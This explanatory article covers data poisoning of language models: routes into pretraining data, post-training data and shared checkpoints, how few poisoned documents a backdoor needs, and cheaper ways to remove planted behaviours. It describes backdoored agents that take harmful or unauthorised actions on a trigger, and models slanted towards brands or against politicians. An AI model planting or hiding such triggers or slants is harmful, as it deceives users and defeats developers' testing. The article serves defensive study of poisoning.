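# Data poisoning that plants hidden behaviours in language models, and whether they can be removed without retraining

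## What does it mean to plant a behaviour in a model's weights?

Data poisoning means placing examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the poisoner wants. A poisoned large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, can have a behaviour that ordinary tests do not reveal, such as favouring one company's products or writing insecure code whenever a request touches on a certain topic. Security researchers have studied poisoning since the 2000s, first in spam filters and similar security software. Similar hidden behaviours can also arise without an attacker, from errors in the data or in the way a developer scores a model's answers. In either case, the developer has to find the behaviour, work out where it came from and remove it, preferably without paying to retrain the model.

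In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs a shopping assistant built on a language model. When customers ask about routers, the assistant compares several brands sensibly. But if a customer mentions a home office, it recommends Brand A almost every time, even though nobody at the retailer asked for this.

### Weights and training

A language model is a large calculation that takes in text as numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each part of the calculation affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as connection strengths that training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. A planted behaviour, such as recommending Brand A, comes from the combined effect of many weights rather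 than any single one, and most of those weights also affect other behaviours.

Training changes the weights in small steps. Take a training example that reads "For a home office, the best router is", followed by "Brand A". The training program runs the model on the first part and reads off *p*, the probability that the model gives to the continuation in the example. From this it computes a loss, L = −log *p*, which is large when the example was a surprise and close to zero when the model expected it. For each weight *w* the program then works out the slope of the loss and moves the weight a little way downhill:

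w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer picks. At the model's output, the step raises the score of the example's own continuation in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to that continuation, and lowers the score of each alternative in proportion to that alternative's probability. If the model assigned Brand A a probability of 2%, 1 − *p* is 0.98. Once the probability reaches 95%, 1 − *p* is only 0.05, so further copies of the example change the model little.

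The same arithmetic shows how a behaviour can become conditional. Within a layer, the slope for a weight is the error at its output multiplied by the signal at its input. If a weight's input represents a feature absent from the text, the signal is zero and the weight doesn't change. So an example about a home office changes the weights that respond to home offices, and also many that respond to routers or to questions in general. Ordinary examples, which favour other brands, then push the shared weights back. They have much less effect on the weights that respond to home offices, because few of them mention one. Features overlap in real networks, but this is roughly how a model can learn a behaviour for home offices and still behave normally elsewhere.

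The aim of training is to find the weights that give the smallest total loss over all the training examples (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017, *BadNets*). Nothing in that total indicates whether an example has been poisoned.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet a good assistant. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example prompts paired with the answers they want. Preference training uses judgements about which of several answers is better, and reinforcement learning rewards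 outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to maths problems. All these stages change the same weights, so bad examples or scores can plant a behaviour at any stage.

### Poison, planted behaviours and backdoors

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data and inserts or modifies samples in it. NIST distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the attacker directly controls the model and its parameters. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) assumes a data poisoner who contributes some training examples but cannot see or alter the rest and has no control over how the training runs.

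A planted behaviour is one that a model learned from poisoned or corrupted examples and that its developer did not intend. Some planted behaviours are always on. If the shopping assistant favoured Brand A in every conversation about routers, any tester who asked about routers could in principle notice, although a mild slant might pass for an opinion. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a certain condition. The trigger is whatever meets that condition, such as a word, phrase, topic or situation. In the invented case, the trigger is the mention of a home office.

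Ordinary testing is poor at catching backdoors because the test questions do not contain the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. The backdoored models instead agreed with the wrong answer when a particular phrase came before the question. Without the phrase, they got about 88% of questions right, no worse than before. A vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens allows about 125 trillion three-token phrases, so a tester who does not know what to look for cannot try them all.

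Training data can plant a behaviour in a model by accident. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s, in which a scanning process had joined words from neighbouring columns. A translation error later put the term into some Iranian papers, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. When the researchers gave models snippets of the original papers, OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently completed them with the nonsense term, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The most likely source is Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, but this is an inference from what is known about each model's training data, which OpenAI and many other developers do not describe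 precisely.

Post-training can also plant behaviours by accident. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models developed a habit of putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to score answers higher when they contained creature words, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. In effect, the personality setting was a trigger that nobody had designed, but the habit also spread beyond it. During training, goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without the personality as in samples with it, and OpenAI found many creature words in model-written answers that it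 had reused for supervised fine-tuning.

Whether a behaviour was introduced deliberately or by accident makes little difference to removing it, because it is in the model's weights either way and the same tools apply. The cause matters more for finding the behaviour, because an attacker has good reason to choose a trigger that testers won't find by chance.

The earliest poisoning attacks did damage that any routine accuracy check would reveal. NIST dates the first known one to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. In 2008 researchers poisoned a spam filter with junk mail full of words from legitimate messages, so that the filter began to block legitimate mail. The backdoor came in 2017 with *BadNets*, in which Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of US street signs to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carried a particular sticker. Accuracy on ordinary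 images fell by less than 1%. Their attacker was hired to do the training and could alter any part of it, which a data poisoner cannot do, but the attack relied mainly on poisoned examples. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) used a sentence as the trigger. With 1% of the training examples poisoned, the trigger worked about 95% of the time at best, and accuracy on clean text stayed close to the unpoisoned model's 84.5%. Those classifiers could only give a wrong label, whereas a language model that writes freely can misbehave in far more ways, which makes it harder to list what a tester should look for.

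### Where an unwanted behaviour can live

Customers always use a model as part of a system, in which a developer has combined one or more models with other parts. ChatGPT, for example, combines OpenAI's models with a chat interface, filters and web access. The assistant's bias towards Brand A could therefore come from any of several parts of the system, and a customer could not tell which from its answers.

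| Place | What would be there | Does data poisoning change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A learned link between home offices and Brand A | Yes |
| System prompt, the operator's text placed before every conversation | A line telling the model to recommend Brand A for home offices | No |
| Stored memory, the notes an assistant keeps between conversations | A note that this customer trusts Brand A | No |
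| Retrieved web pages | A product page with instructions to the assistant hidden in its text | No |
| Malicious code in the model file | A program that runs when a computer loads the model, and that could alter answers or steal data | No |

The term "poisoning" is also used for attacks that don't change a model's weights. In February 2026, Microsoft described what it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning", in which companies hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to try to make users' assistants remember them as trusted sources. Its researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. A router maker might influence customers this way just as it would hope to by poisoning training data, but the instruction is in a stored note rather than the weights, so deleting the note removes it.

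A malicious web page can affect a language model in two ways. An assistant may fetch the page during a conversation and follow an instruction in it, which NIST treats as a separate attack called indirect prompt injection. Or a developer may have collected the page months earlier as pretraining text, in which case training on it can change the model's weights.

Hiding malicious code in a model is a more conventional attack than planting a behaviour in its weights. Microsoft explains in a post on detecting backdoors that a model consists of weights and the code that runs them. An attacker can hide malware in the model's files so that loading the model executes it. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against this, but they can't detect a learned behaviour, because it is stored as numbers in the weights and adds no code for them to recognise. For the same reason, an operator can't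 remove the behaviour by deleting a line, as they could with an instruction in a system prompt.

### Two rates

Suppose a tester writes 200 router questions that mention a home office and 200 that do not. The assistant recommends Brand A in 188 of the first group and 3 of the second. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears, here 188/200, or 94%. The accidental trigger rate is the share of ordinary prompts on which it appears, here 3/200, or 1.5%. (Papers use various names for the second rate, among them "false positive rate" and "untriggered attack success rate".)

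*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoored agents, which are models that can use software tools. In every configuration, the planted behaviour appeared on more than 94% of requests containing the trigger. It appeared on 0.3% or less of 5,000 ordinary requests for the triggers used in the main experiments.

A small accidental trigger rate can still matter because prompts without the trigger far outnumber those with it. If the shop receives 100,000 router questions and 2,000 of them mention a home office, the assistant will recommend Brand A about 1,880 times because of the trigger and about 1,470 times without it. The accidental rate is also uncertain, since three cases in 200 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.3% at 95% confidence.

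A clean model might also recommend Brand A, which may make a decent router. If it did so for 40 of the 200 home offices, the poison would account for only 148 of the 188 recommendations. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to tell whether a model has been poisoned, therefore compares the rates with and without the trigger to those of a clean model. Where its backdoors were successfully planted, behaviour on untriggered prompts mostly stayed close to that baseline. The exception was a backdoor meant to make models answer requests they should refuse. In models with 8 and 12 billion weights, it succeeded on 72 to 82% of triggered prompts, but the rate without the trigger was already 23 to 45%, high enough that a careful developer would not release the model. An always-on behaviour has no trigger, so it can only be measured by comparison with a clean model.

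### What "without retraining" means

Retraining means going back to a point before the poison entered and repeating the training without it. The amount of work depends on when the poison entered. If the bad examples were in a small set of shop conversations used for fine-tuning, the retailer can start again from the model it bought. If they were in the pretraining text, somebody has to repeat weeks or months of training on an enormous number of chips. In both cases, somebody has to know which examples to leave out.

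The cheaper remedies fall into three grades, according to how they treat the weights.

- Changes outside the weights leave the model as it is and act on what goes in, what comes out or what happens in between. An operator can add an instruction to the system prompt, filter the answers, or adjust the activations, the internal numbers that the model computes while it processes an input.
- A weight edit changes the weights directly from a formula, with no further training. The method of Kim and colleagues belongs here: it compares activations on triggered and ordinary prompts, estimates a direction that goes with the backdoor, and cancels that direction in the weights.
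- A short extra training run continues training from the poisoned model, for example on clean prompts and answers. Unlearning is a run of this kind, meant to make a model lose one behaviour or the effect of certain examples.

The standard for judging every repair is a model retrained without the poisoned data, because it answers the home-office question as the assistant should have. Defenders rarely have such a model. Kim and colleagues instead compare the repaired model with the backdoored one. The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as the backdoored model answers the same prompt without the trigger, and its answers to ordinary prompts should not change. This is a sensible target for a backdoor, but it doesn't help with an always-on behaviour, because the model has no unaffected answers to use as a target.

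OpenAI's response to its models' habit of mentioning goblins shows the difference between the grades. For later training, the company dealt with the cause by removing the faulty reward and filtering creature words out of the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found that cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its coding product, for the model not to mention the creatures. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who prefer the original behaviour.

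## How does poisoned data reach a model, and how much does it take?

OpenAI's goblins came from a reward the company set itself. An outsider who wants to plant a behaviour has to get bad examples, or a bad model, into somebody else's work. They could target the web text that developers collect for pretraining, the smaller datasets they buy or download for post-training, or the altered copies of models that people share online.

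### Routes into a model

Pretraining text is the easiest target to reach because anybody can publish on the web. However, an attacker doesn't know, and has little control over, which pages a developer will collect or what its filters will remove. Well-known sources such as Wikipedia are more predictable. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

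Post-training datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets, and fewer people can contribute to them. Developers often get example answers from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker might infiltrate a contractor, although researchers know less about how practical this would be. A dishonest rater could also poison preference data without writing anything, by marking a bad answer as the better of two.

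The remaining route is an altered checkpoint, where a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Some companies let anyone download their models' weights, and other people fine-tune these "open-weight" models for particular jobs and publish the results. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's 12 November report on the post-training supply chain, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both make coding agents act against their users, for instance by running an attacker's code.

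*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the Microsoft report, tested how effective the checkpoint route can be. It assumed an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model, publishes it and then has no control over it, including who downloads it and which software they run it in. The backdoor made the agent take a harmful action when a trigger appeared in the material it was working on. Across two models and three coding tools, the attack success rate reached 96.2%. Some of the backdoored models also scored higher than the clean original on standard benchmarks, so a user choosing by benchmark score would have had reason to pick the poisoned copy.

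Someone who publishes a checkpoint has more power than a data poisoner because they control the whole training run, but the model still learns the hidden behaviour from poisoned examples. Microsoft's Lazarus technique, the subject of its *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), is not data poisoning because it alters a few weights directly.

A user who finds a backdoor in a downloaded checkpoint usually can't remove the bad examples and repeat the fine-tuning, because they don't have the publisher's data. They can often go back to the original model, but then they lose whatever the fine-tuning added.

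### How much posted text survives

An attacker who posts text on the web can't assume that any of it will reach a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds for comments under web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 Common Crawl pages they examined.

Researchers replaced the comments on stored copies of web pages with short questions and answers, without posting anything on live sites. They then ran the copies through the text extraction and filters used to build Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Rules on features such as length and repetition then kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Together, the filters kept about 5.5% of the pages.

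P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extracted) × P(page passes filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attempt on a randomly chosen page would therefore succeed about 0.13% of the time, or once in 750 tries. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would need to target between 100,000 and a million pages. Automated comment spam can operate on that scale.

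Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The 0.13% looks more like an upper limit for Dolma 3's pipeline than a forecast, because it assumes that an attacker can reach and post on every page with a comment section. In a larger sample of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. Counting only those would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. Some sites also have defences against bots that don't show in a stored copy of the page. However, an attacker can create accounts, and another developer's filters could be looser or stricter than Dolma 3's.

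The kind of text also affects whether poison reaches the model. Plain opinions are hard to filter out because they look like ordinary writing. Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages before training on them, to improve the writing. When Graf and colleagues tried this on poisoned pages, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while strings of gibberish survived in 1.2%. In documents meant to plant a backdoor for harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7%.

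Advertisements did not give an attacker a workable way to poison the data. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in the crawled pages, because the stored pages held mostly empty placeholders that a browser would fill later.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%, which can obscure how much text an attacker would have to supply. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, roughly the length of a thousand novels, and 0.0005% is 500,000 tokens, or about five novels. If an attack needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison because developers train them on more text.

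Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested that assumption by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They trained three models for each configuration and also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes, which made 72 models.

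The poisoned data was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each token, so it is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

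The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This more than twentyfold difference had little effect on the result. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training for each size, after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

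Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights to make it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the attack's success rate depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. They then used supervised fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, comply with harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

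The researchers acknowledge limits to this result. Their largest model had 13 billion weights, which is small next to today's leading models. They did not check whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive post-training. They also tested only a few behaviours, and a more complicated one might take more data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. In that study, a backdoor for agents fired on at most 1.4% of prompts after post-training when 0.01% or 0.0005% of the training data was poisoned.

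In its summary of the study, Anthropic argues that an attacker's main obstacle is getting any chosen document into the training set, rather than the exact number of documents needed. Estimates from Graf and colleagues support this, since 250 documents are easy to write but would take hundreds of thousands of attempts to place.

### Why a count can be enough

The 420,000 poisoned tokens still had an effect among 260 billion clean ones, probably because very little of the clean text had anything to do with the trigger.

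Suppose that *n* poisoned examples follow a certain context with answer A, and *m* clean examples follow the same context with something else. If the model gives A the probability *p*, the total loss on these examples is

L = −*n* log *p* − *m* log(1 − *p*)

and it is smallest when *p* = *n*/(*n* + *m*). In other words, a model that can treat this context separately does best by matching the frequencies in the data.

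For a rare trigger, *m* is zero or close to it, so *p* is close to 1 however large the rest of the corpus is, and only *n* matters. If the trigger is a common topic that a fraction *f* of all documents discuss, a corpus of *D* documents contains *m* = *fD* clean examples, and *p* = *n*/(*n* + *fD*). This simplifies to *p* = *s*/(*s* + *f*), where *s* = *n*/*D* is the poisoned share of the corpus, so for a given topic *p* depends only on that share.

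Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents includes 1,000 ordinary pages that recommend routers for a home office. If someone adds 250 pages favouring Brand A, those pages make up 20% of the pages on that topic (250 of 1,250). In a corpus ten times as large, with 10,000 ordinary pages on the topic, the same 250 make up only 2.4%. If the added pages instead used a made-up phrase that no ordinary page contains, they would be the only pages with that phrase in either corpus.

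This is an idealisation, and it doesn't explain why 250 documents worked and 100 did not. A model starts with almost no tendency to produce gibberish after the trigger, and that tendency takes a number of training steps to build. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of successive steps containing poison matters, because each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into the same step.

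The calculation does help interpret their fine-tuning result. The clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of ordinary, harmless instructions, while the researchers kept the number of refusals to harmful requests equal to the number of poisoned examples. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unrelated text doesn't dilute a backdoor, but it provides little evidence of what a large quantity of text that contradicts the poison would do.

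### Where the simple rule runs out

Even for backdoors, 250 poisoned examples are not always enough. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made an agent with 4 billion weights take an extra, unauthorised action. They did 161 training runs with different amounts of poisoned and clean data, and counted a backdoor as planted if its success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

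These results support the idea that the number of poisoned examples determines whether a model learns a backdoor, but the threshold depends on the behaviour and the training method. Near the threshold, chance had a large effect. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random starting point had backdoor success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical.

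The share of poisoned examples still affected whether the behaviour stayed hidden, because a model needs clean examples to learn when not to misbehave. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 planted backdoors had an accidental trigger rate of 2% or less, compared with 7 of 27 when most examples were poisoned.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on 5,000 poisoned examples that linked a user's name to answering in German, but the model gave no German answers. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, which cut the poisoned share from 100% to under 5%, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that contained the name and on none of the prompts without it. Longer training did not account for this, because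 training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

The proposed explanation is a simple regression. Let *a* be the part of the German habit that the model attributes to the task, and *b* the part it attributes to the name. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so the examples determine only the sum *a* + *b*, and training tends to assign most of it to *a*. A test question that mentions the name but concerns another subject then triggers very little of the habit. Clean examples contain the task without the name or the habit, which pushes *a* towards zero, so *b* has to account for the whole habit. Ordinary router questions made the home-office behaviour conditional in the same way.

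The attack still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data did not have this effect. But the finding makes datasets harder to vet, because a developer who fine-tunes a test model on a suspicious dataset alone may see nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by mixing that dataset with good data.

### Does a shift in opinion depend on the share?

By the argument above, an attacker who wants to change the opinions a model expresses about a widely discussed subject should need to poison a certain share of the training data, rather than a fixed number of examples. This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than one might expect.

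General damage to a model does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching pairs of models, one on clean text and the other with a known share ε of corrupted text, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

In a simple theory, the exponent *a* would be 2, because the poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near a minimum of the loss a move of that size raises the loss only by about ε². Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. They suggest that rare but informative examples in the data are responsible. They measured how well a model predicts text, which is different from measuring its opinions.

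Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that included planted claims favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a sentence favouring the promoted company a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted claims did so 52 to 55% of the time.

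If the share were all that mattered, a given share should have the same effect at every size. At 0.1% this was roughly true, with shifts of 19 to 21 percentage points throughout. But at 0.001% the shift grew steadily with size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The larger models also read more text, about 40 tokens per weight, so the same share contained 20 times as many poisoned tokens. Converting the shares into tokens gives a different picture:

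| Poisoned tokens | Model size (weights) | Total training tokens | Poisoned share | Shift towards the promoted company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 28.4 billion | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 28.4 billion | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

Similar numbers of poisoned examples had similar effects on the two models, even though their share of the training data differed by a factor of ten. On these figures, the number of poisoned examples predicts the effect better than their share does. But the models also differ in size, and the larger one may have learned more from each example, which would have offset the dilution. Nobody has yet separated the effect of model size from that of dilution.

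This may be consistent with the calculation because "Boeing or Airbus?" is a narrow question. Few documents in a general web corpus compare the two directly, so a planted preference between them may behave more like a rare trigger than a broad opinion. An attempt to change a model's general political outlook would have to compete with much more opposing text. The share of poisoned data ought to matter in that case, but neither Graf and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues tested it.

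The shifts in the table also come from models tested straight after pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations, the 1.3-billion-weight model's preference was only 2.3 to 3.3 points above that of a clean model, whatever share of poisoned data it had received. For someone hoping to influence a finished assistant, the weaker effect after fine-tuning is a bigger problem than the size of the corpus.

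### Outside the laboratory

In all the experiments so far, researchers controlled the training data and could compare the result with a clean model. Outside the laboratory, people have made many attempts to influence what chatbots say, but it is often unclear whether any of them changed a model's weights.

The clearest cases worked through search. In March 2026 Chinese television exposed a trade in which sellers tried to get chatbots to recommend their products by putting promotional material online for them to find. An assistant with web access can repeat this material on the day it appears, long before any developer could train a model on it. The exposé is good evidence that such marketing can influence answers, but not that it has altered a model. The hidden instructions that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons are a similar case, because they targeted an assistant's stored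 memory rather than the model itself.

State propaganda is harder to classify because it can reach a chatbot's answers through training or through search. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, republishes so much material for so few human readers that some researchers suspect it is meant for AI systems. In a 2025 audit, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network and sometimes linked to its articles. A link suggests that the chatbot found the article by searching. An answer without a link could come from the model's training, from a search whose sources the chatbot did not display, or from other sites that carried the same claim.

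The network can produce enough text. A thousand articles of 500 tokens each contain 500,000 tokens, more than Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor. But a propagandist wants to change answers to ordinary questions about a war or an election, which many other documents also discuss, and the articles have to get past filters for repetition and quality. The network may have succeeded, but nobody has proved it, and the 250-document result is not enough to conclude that it has.

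Online groups that call on people to "poison AI" are openly trying to alter models' weights. They encourage website owners to feed corrupted text to the programs that collect training data. No one has publicly measured how much of this text developers have kept, or publicly traced a change in a commercial model to it.

The best evidence that stray web text can plant a behaviour in a commercial model still comes from an accident. Snoswell and colleagues found the nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" in newer models but not in older ones. Someone could test the effect of a propaganda campaign in a similar way, by comparing models trained before and after it with web search and memory switched off. Even a clear difference would leave some doubt about the cause, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. Only the developer could check whether the campaign's pages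 were in the training data.

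## Can poisoning make a model quietly favour a product or a person?

A propagandist who got pages into a developer's training data would want a model that answers most questions sensibly but favours one side on a few. The invented shopping assistant is biased in the same way. Brand A may make a decent router, so a customer who gets that recommendation has no reason to complain. The assistant recommends Brand A too often, but nobody can see that in a single conversation.

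Poisoning can slant a model's answers all the time or only when a trigger appears. Often the trigger is the subject itself, so the answers are slanted only when someone asks about a certain company or politician. A slant is harder to detect than gibberish, which a tester notices at once, because the tester has to tally a large number of answers to find it.

### Room for more than one good answer

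In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) showed that models that summarise, translate or continue text can be trained to slant their output a chosen way whenever the input contains a chosen name. For example, a summary of an article that mentioned a certain company would be favourable, while other summaries stayed normal. Scores for the planted slant rose by 20 to 30%, and the models largely kept their accuracy on standard measures.

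Those accuracy scores were unlikely to reveal the slant. The usual score for summaries measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, not whether it is true or balanced. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that this sort of slant only works on tasks with several acceptable outputs. An article has many fair summaries, so a poisoned model can produce a flattering one, whereas a classifier that labels a hostile review as friendly is wrong. Product recommendations leave even more room for slant, because there is often no correct answer to compare them with.

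Their main method changed the training procedure, which a data poisoner can't do. Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) got similar effects from poisoned examples alone. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, they poisoned between 1% and 10% of a fine-tuning set of 52,000 examples so that models would mention a fast-food brand in their answers. The brand appeared more often as the poisoned share rose, and larger models were more susceptible. The quality of the writing hardly changed. For a model with 6.7 billion weights, the perplexity of its answers, as measured by a separate model, was 2.55 without poison and 2.78 with 10% of the examples poisoned.

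Shu and colleagues conclude that a user would find it hard to notice anything wrong. This is fair for some of their examples, such as a suggestion for a themed dinner party, but less so for another, in which the model lists the American chain among Sweden's most famous companies. A model that inserts a brand into unrelated answers is easier to catch than one that favours it only when the subject comes up.

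### How far an opinion moves

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) planted opinions that depended on the topic. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight version of Alpaca, an early open model, on 52,000 examples. They gave it 200 open-ended requests about each topic, and ChatGPT rated each answer as positive, neutral or negative. With 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data, negative answers about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%, and with 26 they rose to 26%. Using 520 added little, perhaps because some questions, such as whom Biden served under as vice president, leave no room for a negative answer.

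The results with 520 poisoned examples varied a good deal between topics:

| Topic | Negative answers: clean model, then after negative poison | Positive answers: clean model, then after positive poison |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0%, then 44.5% | 82.5%, then 93.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0%, then 72.0% | 82.0%, then 97.0% |
| Abortion | 10.0%, then 32.0% | 35.5%, then 73.0% |

The slant had little effect on questions about comparable subjects, and ratings for general requests stayed the same. Quality dropped on the poisoned topics. GPT-4 rated the answers about Biden 7.3 out of 10 before negative poisoning and 5.3 after. A developer who tracked quality by topic might notice the drop, but the researchers read the answers and found the bias hard to identify without checking outside sources.

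Yan and colleagues suspect that the model was easiest to turn against OpenAI because its training data contained little about the company, whereas people have written about abortion for decades. This fits the earlier argument that clean text competes with the poison. If they are right, a new product or an emerging politician would be more vulnerable than an old controversy, although three topics are limited evidence.

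The researchers also tried two defences. In the first, they had ChatGPT score the training examples for quality and dropped those with low scores. This removed most of the poison in most settings and brought negative answers about Biden and OpenAI back to roughly the clean level, though it worked less well for abortion. In the second, they told the model in each request to answer accurately and avoid bias. This barely changed the slant in the 7-billion-weight model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

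Always-on preferences can also enter during pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. The poison covered 50 product comparisons, such as one printer brand against another, and 50 factual comparisons in which the planted answer was false. If the researchers divided the poison evenly, each comparison got about a million tokens. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the models still tended to favour the planted product or answer on questions they had not seen.

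Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to two opposing sentences, as Graf and colleagues did with Boeing and Airbus. This measures a preference, but not how often a chatbot would recommend the printer. Fine-tuning removed most of the preference that Graf and colleagues had planted. However, the two experiments used different poison and different post-training, so it is unclear how much of a preference planted in pretraining would remain in a finished assistant.

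A developer's model can inherit a bias without being trained on the poisoned data. Many companies train small models on the answers of larger ones, which is called distillation. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* reports that an attacker can plant subtle biases in the larger model with very little poisoned data, and that the smaller model then picks them up.

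### Is praise harder to plant than criticism?

Yan and colleagues found that negative poison moved answers about Biden and OpenAI much further than positive poison did. The obvious explanation is that the clean model's answers were already positive more than 80% of the time. In February 2026 another group of researchers examined this difference in more than 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that bias a model's answers. They assumed that the attacker was the company building the model and had full control over training, so the poisoned share of the training data could range from 5% to 100%.

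Most of their experiments used Llama 2 7B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and the same three topics. They compared a "syntactic" trigger, a particular word that need not relate to the topic, with a "semantic" trigger, the topic itself. Another model, GPT-5-nano, scored each answer for negativity, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

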